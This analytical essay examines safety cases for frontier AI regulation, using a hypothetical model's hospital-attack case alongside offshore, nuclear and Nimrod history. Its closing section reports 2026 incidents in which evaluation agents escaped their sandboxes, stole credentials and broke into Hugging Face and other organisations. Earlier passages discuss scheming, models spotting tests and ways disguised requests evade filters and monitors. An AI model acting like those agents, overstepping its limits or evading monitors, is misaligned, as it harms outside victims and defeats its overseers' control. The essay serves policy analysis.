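British safety law requires anyone who creates a risk to reduce it until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose Model M enables an average of 0.01 hospital attacks a year, and each does $50 million of harm. Checking every customer's identity would halve that rate, preventing an average of 0.005 × $50 million = $250,000 of harm a year. If the checks cost $300,000 a year, the developer would have to introduce them, even though they cost slightly more than they save. If they cost $2 million a year, eight times the benefit, the developer could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate, but an inspector could disagree because the law sets no fixed ratio.

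Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the cost of reducing it, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

AI has no agreed equivalent. The calculation above needs a probability that nobody can measure for Model M. Engineers also judge what is reasonably practicable partly by established good practice, of which frontier developers have little. Extreme harms cause a further problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that a standard risk assessment would treat the severity as infinite if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this difficulty. That seems optimistic, because ALARP also compares costs with harms, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

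Proposed criteria for AI vary widely. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for a mass-casualty event is one in ten million a year. The example case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses a target of 1 in 10,000 and lists the figure's lack of a derivation as a defeater. The criterion in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is qualitative. The company won't deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and its leaders can accept or reject the advice of the internal group that assesses this. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

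A regulator could set a limit for hospital attacks before there is agreement on every AI risk, publish its reasons, and revise the limit as evidence accumulates. It needs some criterion, because without one a developer can't know when its argument is finished and the regulator can't explain why it rejected that argument.

### Proposals for AI

Much of the work on AI safety cases builds on two papers from 2024. One of them, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), describes four kinds of argument: inability to cause a catastrophe, control measures, trustworthiness and, for much more powerful systems, deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

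Buhl and colleagues focused on how companies and governments could use safety cases. They like the flexibility, because each developer can choose the methods that suit its system and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite its tests for every new model. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

In 2024, researchers at AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The developer first lists the ways someone could use the model to do serious damage. It then chooses test tasks to represent the difficult steps, argues that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the real steps, and reports the results. The template is useful because it exposes assumptions that aren't visible in a benchmark score alone. The developer may have overlooked a method of attack, chosen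 tasks harder than the real steps, or not tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

Model M's developer couldn't use this template, because the model solved 78 of 100 exercises when it had ten attempts at each. Other developers will have the same problem as models improve. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to *scheme*, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) came out of an outside review of that case. The example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses part of DeepMind's argument but relies mainly on other safeguards, and the paper says there are strong reasons to remove the part about inability.

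Arguments that a model is trustworthy are less developed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that teaches a model honesty by training it to debate. The developer would have to show that the model is good at the debate game, that good play implies mostly honest answers, that the model stays about as honest once deployed, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The paper lists research problems that need solutions before the argument could persuade anyone.

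### What companies do now

Anthropic rebuilt its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around *Risk Reports*, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models. In a risk report, the company estimates the risk instead of arguing, as it would in a safety case, that the risk is low enough. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not completely negligible. A regulator would still have to decide whether that level of risk is acceptable.

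In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

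The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A second member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before release.

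These rules cover training and internal use, which a sales licence would not. But OpenAI wrote the rules and sets the acceptance criterion, and its leaders make the decision, so the burden of proof is on one group of employees to persuade another.

### A safety case for Model M

Suppose Model M's developer needs a regulator's approval, and has done more testing than in the earlier examples. All the figures here are invented.

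Nobody can show that Model M will never help a novice disable a hospital network, so the developer restates its original claim with a number. It now claims that in one year of sale, novices will disable an average of fewer than 0.02 hospital networks that they could not have disabled without Model M, a rate of less than one attack in fifty years. The claim covers internet sales with the present filters and no new tools.

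Because the developer can't argue that Model M lacks the skill, it argues that a novice would need several hours with the model, that the filters would stop nearly everyone, and that staff would cut off the rest before they could do any damage. The argument has six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: even without filters, a novice needs at least four hours with Model M | 60 novices attacked a copy of a hospital network with an unfiltered version; the fastest took nine hours | Better scaffolding could cut the time to less than four hours |
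| Safeguards: at most 1 novice in 100 gets past the refusals and filters | 300 novices spent a day trying, with a list of every trick published online; all failed | Someone may publish a better trick next month |
| Monitoring: the system flags at least 99% of the remaining attacks within an hour | Staff hid 300 staged attacks in ordinary traffic; the system flagged them all in time | An attacker may split the work among several accounts, so that no conversation looks suspicious |
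| Response: staff cut off the attacker within an hour of a flag | Staff met the limit in 40 surprise drills, some at night and on holidays | The attacker may open a new account and carry on |
| Security: nobody can run Model M without its safeguards | Hired attackers failed to steal the weights; access logs show no unexplained copying | An employee may copy the weights |
| Version: customers use the same system that the developer tested | A program compares the model's files every day | The program may check the model's files but not its filters |

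The developer also assumes, from police records, that about 100 novices a year will make a serious attempt. At most one of them should get past the filters. The monitoring system should miss no more than 1% of those who do, and staff can stop the others within two hours, when they need at least four. The expected number of successful attacks is therefore at most

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year,

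which is half the limit.

The multiplication also has a defeater, because wording that hides a request from the filters may also hide it from the monitoring system. If the system missed one in five of the attacks that fooled the filters, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year, ten times the limit. The 300 staged attacks wouldn't reveal this if staff had turned off the filters and typed the requests plainly. To answer the defeater, the developer would have to repeat the exercise with disguised requests, starting with the tricks that red-teamers used to beat the filters before the repairs.

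Other defeaters need a change to the system as well as another test. The developer could link accounts by payment card and device, then run drills in which the attacker can return under a new name. The developer can also make it harder for an employee to copy the weights, but can't make it impossible, so it would leave that defeater open and ask the regulator to accept the remaining risk.

The response times are plausible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing in the model activity it monitors. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers. Monitoring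 millions of customers' conversations would be harder than monitoring a company's own experiments, because far more of the conversations would look odd for innocent reasons.

### How doubt adds up

If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 6 × 5% = 30%, so the reviewer can be at least 70% confident that all six are true. If the sub-claims are independent, the figure is 0.95^6, or about 74%. It could be as high as 95% if the sub-claims can be false only because of a single hidden flaw that makes all of them false. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole set, the reviewer would need about 99.2% confidence in each sub-claim.

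This doubt can matter more than the risk that the case calculates. Suppose the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year if all six sub-claims are true and 0.2 if any of them is false. With 74% confidence, the overall figure is

0.74 × 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06 a year,

or three times the limit. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer would gain little from better filters if the reviewer still doubted the trial that measured them.

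Critics have good reasons to distrust such numbers. The 95% is usually somebody's judgement, and nobody has a record of hundreds of similar claims about AI to show how often such judgements are right. A developer that needs 95% overall can work backwards and claim 99.2% confidence in every sub-claim. A sub-claim that nobody thought of is left out of the calculation, which has the same effect as treating it as certain. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that the methods can produce implausible results.

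Multiplying the confidence figures can also underestimate safety, because it gives the chance that every sub-claim is true, and the hospitals may be safe even if one is false. If the filters stop everyone, it doesn't matter that the response team is slow. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly finds that many defeaters would be fatal to an argument from inability alone but matter less when other safeguards support the case. A regulator could reasonably use the calculation to find the weakest step and demand better evidence for it, but it would be unwise to approve a model because the developer's figures multiply to more than 95%.

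### Does the argument start too late?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the safety specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan, objects that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. It says AI safety cases mainly argue that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because they reduced its hazards throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

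Some advocates of safety cases want developers to begin them before training. A developer would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce any it couldn't eliminate, and record what risk remains and who has accepted it. Model M's developer might remove attack software from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add filters for those it fails to refuse. It would document each decision at the time.

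The criticism applies to the case above, where nearly all the evidence about Model M's behaviour comes from the finished model. A record of what went into the training data would be especially valuable if the model can recognise tests, because the record doesn't depend on how the model behaves during them. Evidence from development can strengthen a case, but for now it can't replace the final tests. An aircraft engineer can calculate the effect of a thicker wing spar, whereas an AI developer mostly has to train the model and test it to find out what a change did. One of the paper's own examples of risk reduction, a training method that reportedly cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, relies on test results.

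### Does writing the case distort people's judgement?

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and may stop looking once the document seems convincing. The engineer Nancy Leveson has made similar criticisms of safety cases in older industries.

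Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a good safety case grows out of collecting evidence about risks, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", meaning bad safety cases written to get a signature. They may be right about good practice, but a company racing to release a model is likely to produce paper safety.

A dissent report should help, since someone then has the job of proving the others wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggested also reviewing a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that reviewing both would fail for AI.

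Internal dissent works only if employees feel free to write bluntly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that it dismissed the three for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The company also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but a regulator could avoid having to decide by having someone outside the company write the dissent report.

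### Is safety engineering the right model?

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, doubts that AI resembles the industries from which the safety case came. Those industries mostly manage complicated machines made of parts that engineers understand. An AI system may have few parts, but the most important one is a model that nobody understands well. The danger comes from opponents, either people who misuse the model or the model itself, and opponents can look for weaknesses in a way that metal fatigue can't. An attacker who learned how Model M's monitoring worked, for example, would target its open defeaters.

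Security specialists have tried to adapt safety cases to deal with attackers, but the work is still experimental, and even *Clear, Compelling Arguments* acknowledges significant differences between safety and security. For Model M, this makes the trial with 300 novices the weakest evidence in the table. The trial measured how often novices failed with the tricks available at the time, and one new trick could let all 100 of the year's attackers through. The developer would have to assume that the failure rate can change suddenly and promise to suspend sales when it does.

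Supporters of safety cases can accept most of this and still want them. They reply that if developers can't yet write a convincing argument that their most capable models are safe, a regulator ought to know that before the models go on sale. I think this reply has force only if the regulator is willing to refuse to let the models be sold.

### Can the regulator refuse?

Buhl and colleagues count the lack of capacity to review safety cases among the main obstacles. Placing the burden of proof on the company helps only if the regulator can recognise a bad answer. A regulator with five specialists might receive 400 pages from a company with hundreds of them, and the company could always answer a question with another 50 pages.

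Politicians and companies can also put pressure on the regulator. When the law requires an argument that satisfies the regulator, a minister has much more room to insist that a particular case is good enough than when it requires a fixed score. The same discretion lets the regulator accept kinds of evidence that nobody foresaw when the law was written, so legislators can't remove the weakness without losing much of the flexibility that attracted them.

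They can make refusal easier, though. The law could charge developers for the review, so that the regulator can hire specialists, and require the regulator to publish a reason for every approval. The law could also limit the length of the main argument and leave the details to appendices. A regulator could start with narrow claims like the one about hospitals, where a reviewer can at least list the steps of an attack, before trying to judge whether a model is safe in general.

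### Hazards that nobody listed

All six sub-claims in Model M's safety case concern a novice who attacks a hospital. If the model were dangerous in a way nobody had imagined, the developer could defend all six and still get it approved. Adding the claim "we have identified every important hazard" wouldn't help much, because no test could confirm it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees used it. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured those failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi worries that OpenAI's approach to safety cases still relies on listing dangers one by one, and doubts that the full set of guidelines would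 amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

A developer can partly address unforeseen risks with arguments that don't depend on a list of predicted ones. If a model has no route to the internet, it can't attack an outside network, whatever its goals. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Such an argument still needs evidence that the barrier holds, but it covers goals and methods that nobody predicted.

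Model M's customers want to use it on real networks, so its developer can't isolate it in the same way. The developer could first sell it to 50 security firms that agree to close monitoring, then review the safety case again before each wider release. An unforeseen failure would then probably affect fewer hospitals, though one firm with access to a hospital's systems might be enough to cause the harm.

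## What safety cases achieved in offshore oil, nuclear power and military aviation

Model M's safety case is invented, but British industries have relied on real ones for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Offshore oil companies had to write them after a fire killed 167 people on a North Sea platform in 1988. The Royal Air Force also had a safety case for a reconnaissance aircraft, but it missed the risk of fire. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

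### Piper Alpha and the old rules

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing. The day shift had removed the valve for maintenance, and the written permit system had failed to warn the night shift. Gas liquids leaked and exploded, and the fire destroyed the platform.

Britain had plenty of rules for offshore safety, which Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, trace back to an onshore regime from the 1930s. The rules told companies in detail what to do, so companies concentrated on complying and had little reason to study the particular dangers of each platform. In 1980 a government committee advised against giving responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, and the Department of Energy, which also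 wanted the oil produced, kept that responsibility.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that operators should have to identify their own major hazards and show that these were under control. His 1990 report made 106 recommendations, including that every installation have a safety case and that HSE take over responsibility for offshore safety.

### What an operator submits

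Under regulations made in 1992, the operator of each platform or rig must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks to workers as low as reasonably practicable, and show that its management system can keep them that low. HSE's specialists then decide whether to accept this safety case. Since the end of November 1995 it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted one.

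HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that inspectors reviewing the first safety cases sent the operator an "issue note" when they had a serious concern. By March 1995 they had sent 13 about problems the operator had to resolve before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. As a result, one operator replaced six mooring lines and another agreed to add heat protection to the routes to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

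In a sample of cases, however, only about 10% of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement. Operators answered the rest with clarifications or extra information. This could mean that most of the work was paperwork, but HSE argues that operators fixed many problems before submitting their cases because they knew inspectors would read them. This is plausible, but HSE acknowledged that it could not easily measure the effect.

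HSE also found that some companies submitted the safety case for a new design too late for the review to affect the project. Companies can't write a detailed safety case until they have a detailed design, and by then changes are expensive. Model M's developer would have the same problem, because most of the evidence about a model's behaviour exists only after training.

### Did the platforms become safer?

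The evaluation examined 13 safety cases that gave risk figures before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths on those installations fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. HSE called this a potential reduction and said it probably had several causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* later reported that, by HSE's estimate, the regime had already cut average individual risk by about 70%.

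The operators calculated these figures themselves, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so the same level of risk across the industry would have meant 4 / 0.08 = 50 deaths a year, far more than occurred in a typical year. The sample may have included unusually dangerous platforms, or the operators may have overestimated the initial risk.

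Oil and gas leaks are better evidence, because they happen often and any of them might ignite. Acheampong and colleagues found that the number of leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after adjusting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. That is a fall of about 40% over the whole period. Major leaks fell further, from an average of 19 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than 4 by 2012.

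The timing of the fall in leaks makes it harder to credit the safety case. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, the leak rate stayed within 10% of its 1995 level for a decade, then dropped by about 40% between 2005 and 2008. Their estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in major leaks and suggests a problem with the data. When they added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Depending on the version of the model, the estimated trend ranged from a fall of 5% a year to a rise of 2%.

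Nobody can make a proper comparison with the years before the regulations, because the detailed records in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* begin in October 1992. Several other things also changed at about the same time:

- Companies installed new equipment. Oil & Gas Journal reports that hardware accounted for about 80% of the £2.3–2.6 billion that the industry spent on Lord Cullen's recommendations. Some of it would have made platforms safer without any safety case, but some operators may have bought it because writing the case revealed a hazard.
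- HSE replaced the Department of Energy, so operators had a new inspector as well as a new document.
- British oil and gas production peaked in 1999. Falling production can mean fewer chances for a leak, although ageing platforms can mean more.
- The disaster had frightened everyone. Of the 21 companies in HSE's survey, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report.

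Britain has not had another disaster like Piper Alpha, but this is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. If such a disaster would have happened once every 20 years on average under the old rules, and the new rules made no difference, the chance of 30 years without one would still be e^(−30/20), or about 22%.

Safety cases probably helped. One manager said that the regulations had forced the company "to go back to first principles", and some of the hazards that operators found would probably have hurt someone. But no study has separated the effect of the safety case from the other changes that followed the fire.

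### Montara and Deepwater Horizon

Australia also required safety cases offshore when a well at the Montara platform in the Timor Sea blew out in August 2009. The well leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks, though nobody died. A government inquiry found that the operator had relied on a cement barrier without testing it properly and had not installed one of the backup barriers. One authority reviewed the safety cases for offshore facilities, while another oversaw the wells and had approved the operator's plans with too little scrutiny. Australia later gave both jobs to one national regulator.

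The Montara accident shows that a hazard can go unchecked when two reviewers are responsible for different parts of an operation. If one agency reviewed the sale of Model M and another its use inside the company, each might assume that the other had checked who could copy the weights. The accident doesn't show that a carefully reviewed safety case is useless, because the review that failed was of the well.

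Eight months after Montara, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The presidential commission on the disaster wanted American regulators to borrow from the North Sea approach. The government instead required operators to run safety management systems and have them audited, but did not require officials to accept a safety case for each rig.

Law professor Rena Steinzor was one critic of importing the British system. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites her objection that a safety case depends on the regulatory culture around it. An agency with too few engineers, facing companies with many lawyers, might accept whatever it received. Supporters could answer that detailed rules hadn't prevented the Deepwater Horizon disaster either, and that a weak agency will struggle with any system.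 Both points seem right to me, but a weak agency that can check whether a valve is present may be unable to judge a 400-page argument that the valve is unnecessary.

### How Britain licenses nuclear reactors

A company that runs a nuclear reactor in Britain needs a site licence, which requires it to keep an adequate safety case for as long as the plant exists. Engineers who did not write the case check it first. A safety committee that includes outsiders then advises the company on the most important proposals. Finally, the case goes to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which can withhold permission.

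Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has several hundred inspectors and other specialists, in subjects such as reactor physics, structural strength and human error, for a few dozen licensed sites. They examine the most important parts of a safety case in depth rather than reading all of it, and the companies pay for their time. ONR's assessments of new reactor designs have usually taken about five years, and operators must review the whole safety case of an existing plant roughly every ten years.

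A regulator's review of a safety case can keep a nuclear reactor shut, as happened at the Hunterston B power station in Scotland. In 2018, inspectors found more cracks in the graphite core of one of its reactors than the safety case allowed for. The reactor stayed shut while the operator, EDF, prepared a new case arguing that the control rods would still drop into the cracked core during an earthquake. The Office for Nuclear Regulation did not allow a restart until August 2020, and then only for a limited period.

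EDF could make this argument because engineers understand how graphite cracks. They could photograph the core, calculate how the cracks would spread, and shake a scale model to see whether the rods would jam. ONR's specialists could check each step. EDF also had time, since a power station runs for decades. The developer of Model M would probably stop selling it before a five-year review ended.

Britain has had no major reactor accident under this system. But American reactors also became safer over the same decades under more prescriptive rules, so Britain's record doesn't show that safety cases work better.

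### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded after refuelling in the air over southern Afghanistan. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees and caught fire in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, traces the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

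The Ministry of Defence had hired the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write a safety case for the fleet. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his report, *The Nimrod Review*.

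Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people who wrote its safety case therefore searched old design documents for confirmation that it was safe, instead of looking hard for ways it could catch fire. The long record was also less reassuring than it looked, because the aircraft were now older and flying more demanding missions. Model M's developer could make the same mistake if its last three models had caused no known harm but customers were giving Model M longer tasks and more access to their networks.

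Three organisations could have caught the error.

BAE Systems wrote the safety case but did not finish it. According to the review's summary, copied in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. At meetings in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open.

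That customer, the ministry's project team, gave the work to a relatively junior person with too little supervision and failed to read BAE's reports carefully. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes this as outsourcing the ministry's thinking along with the document. The team also failed to involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Few of them knew the safety case existed, although they could have told its authors about fuel leaks.

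The independent adviser, a defence technology company called QinetiQ, also failed to read the reports properly. It asked few useful questions and endorsed the work without examining the evidence, so its independence was of little value.

The ministry owned the aircraft, needed them in Afghanistan and regulated their safety, so it did not have to persuade an outside regulator that they were safe, as offshore operators have to persuade HSE. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a separate regulator.

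Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with help from front-line crews. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing dangers instead of assuming safety. He complained of diagrams several yards long, and of auditors who checked how a safety case had been produced but not whether it was any good.

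Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a decade after he brought safety cases to the North Sea. The train companies also had safety cases, but witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote them, staff found them unhelpful, and auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the railway.

### Leveson's argument

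Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks these failures come from the method itself. Her argument, which Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, sets out, goes roughly like this:

1. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe or want to show. Psychologists call this *confirmation bias*.
2. A safety case asks its authors to show that a system is safe, so they will tend to overlook reasons why it isn't.
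3. Reviewers begin with the authors' argument and are likely to adopt the same way of thinking.
4. Companies often write the case after the design is finished, when it is cheaper to argue that a fault is acceptable than to remove it.
5. There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

She concludes that regulators should make engineers search for ways the system could cause harm, starting early enough to change the design, rather than rest their approval on an argument for safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

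Even supporters of safety cases mostly accept the point about confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible. Supporters and critics disagree about whether safety cases make the bias worse. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion among specialists on The System Safety Mailing List, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too. Another contributor knew companies that had presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them.

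These are impressions, and even experienced people find it hard to see a bias they all share. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also make Ladkin's example less convincing than it was in 2014, because they suggest that civil aviation also has trouble with reviewers who start from the manufacturer's account. That partly defends safety cases, since abandoning them would not remove the problem.

In reply to Leveson's fourth point, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. They are right about good practice, but work on the Nimrod safety case started about three decades after the aircraft was designed, and some oil companies submitted their design cases too late to matter. An AI regulator could refuse to read a case that the developer began after training the model, but could not easily tell whether an earlier draft had influenced anything.

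Defenders reply to the fifth point that almost no safety activity has better evidence. Habli and colleagues observe that researchers haven't established whether most such activities work or are worth their cost. Leveson's preferred method would have to pass the same test. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to doubt large claims for safety cases, but not a reason to prefer her method.

I think her conclusion is stronger as advice about what to put in a safety case than as a reason to abolish safety cases. A well-structured argument can't replace a thorough search for hazards, but a regulator can require that search and then ask the developer to defend its response to each hazard found.

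### Can anyone show that safety cases work?

Accidents are too rare and have too many causes to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them, so researchers have mostly studied narrower questions. Some have asked practitioners what they think, which helps to find common mistakes but can't show that fewer people die. In HSE's survey of 1,102 offshore workers, for example, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But nearly a quarter believed that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote them.

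The evidence for numerical methods of calculating confidence in a safety case is no better. Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who found that these methods could give implausible results, also examined how the inventors had tested them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that the inventors seldom used controlled experiments or historical data. They usually worked through one example and showed that the answer looked reasonable.

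Researchers could better test part of the question by giving 40 teams of engineers the same design, containing ten hidden faults, and asking half to write a safety case and half to do a hazard analysis without one. If the safety-case teams found six faults on average and the others found eight, Leveson's worry about bias would have real support. The experiment would not measure whether regulators act on what they read, which seems to have mattered at least as much in the cases above.

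### What AI regulators would need

Offshore and nuclear regulators can refuse permission to operate. An offshore operator can't run its platform without an accepted safety case, and EDF had to wait for the nuclear regulator's permission at Hunterston. American law gives nobody comparable authority over frontier models, so officials used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5. Legislators could create that authority without any scientific advance.

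Creating an expert regulator would be harder. AISI and CAISI employ capable testers, but judging a developer's whole argument is a different job from testing a model, and ONR has had decades to train people for it. Unprepared reviewers may handle a long safety case as badly as the Nimrod project team did. An AI regulator with few specialists could start by returning any case in which the developer had left a serious hazard open without saying so on the first page.

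AI also has no equivalent to the known physics of graphite or burning fuel, so a reviewer can't calculate what Model M will do when a customer gives it an unfamiliar task. A reviewer can still check the ordinary engineering claims in its safety case, such as those about whether the model's computers are connected to the internet, who can copy the weights, and how quickly staff respond to an alarm at night. Developers could make their safety cases easier to check by relying more on claims like these and less on predictions of how the model will behave.

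The last gap is in accident data. British offshore operators reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, of which only 192 were major. Most did no serious harm, but they gave regulators data to work with between disasters. An AI regulator could require developers to report every time a filter failed or an agent left its assigned task, whether or not anyone was hurt. Reported failures would probably rise at first as companies got better at noticing them, so the regulator should not punish a developer just for reporting more than its rivals.

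## The AI agent incidents of 2026 judged under each approach

Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people without anyone telling them to. All the attacks described here happened while testers were measuring how well the models could hack. This makes them hard to address through regulation that begins when a developer wants to sell a model.

### What happened

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To measure the most its models could do, it had switched off the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's incident report, they got out through a shared server that supplied their software, found other people's login details online, and used these to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and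 copied four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, already sold to customers in a version with safeguards, played a smaller part.

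Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which gave it access to a security company. An internal research model broke into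 a third organisation and stopped when it identified the target as real. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

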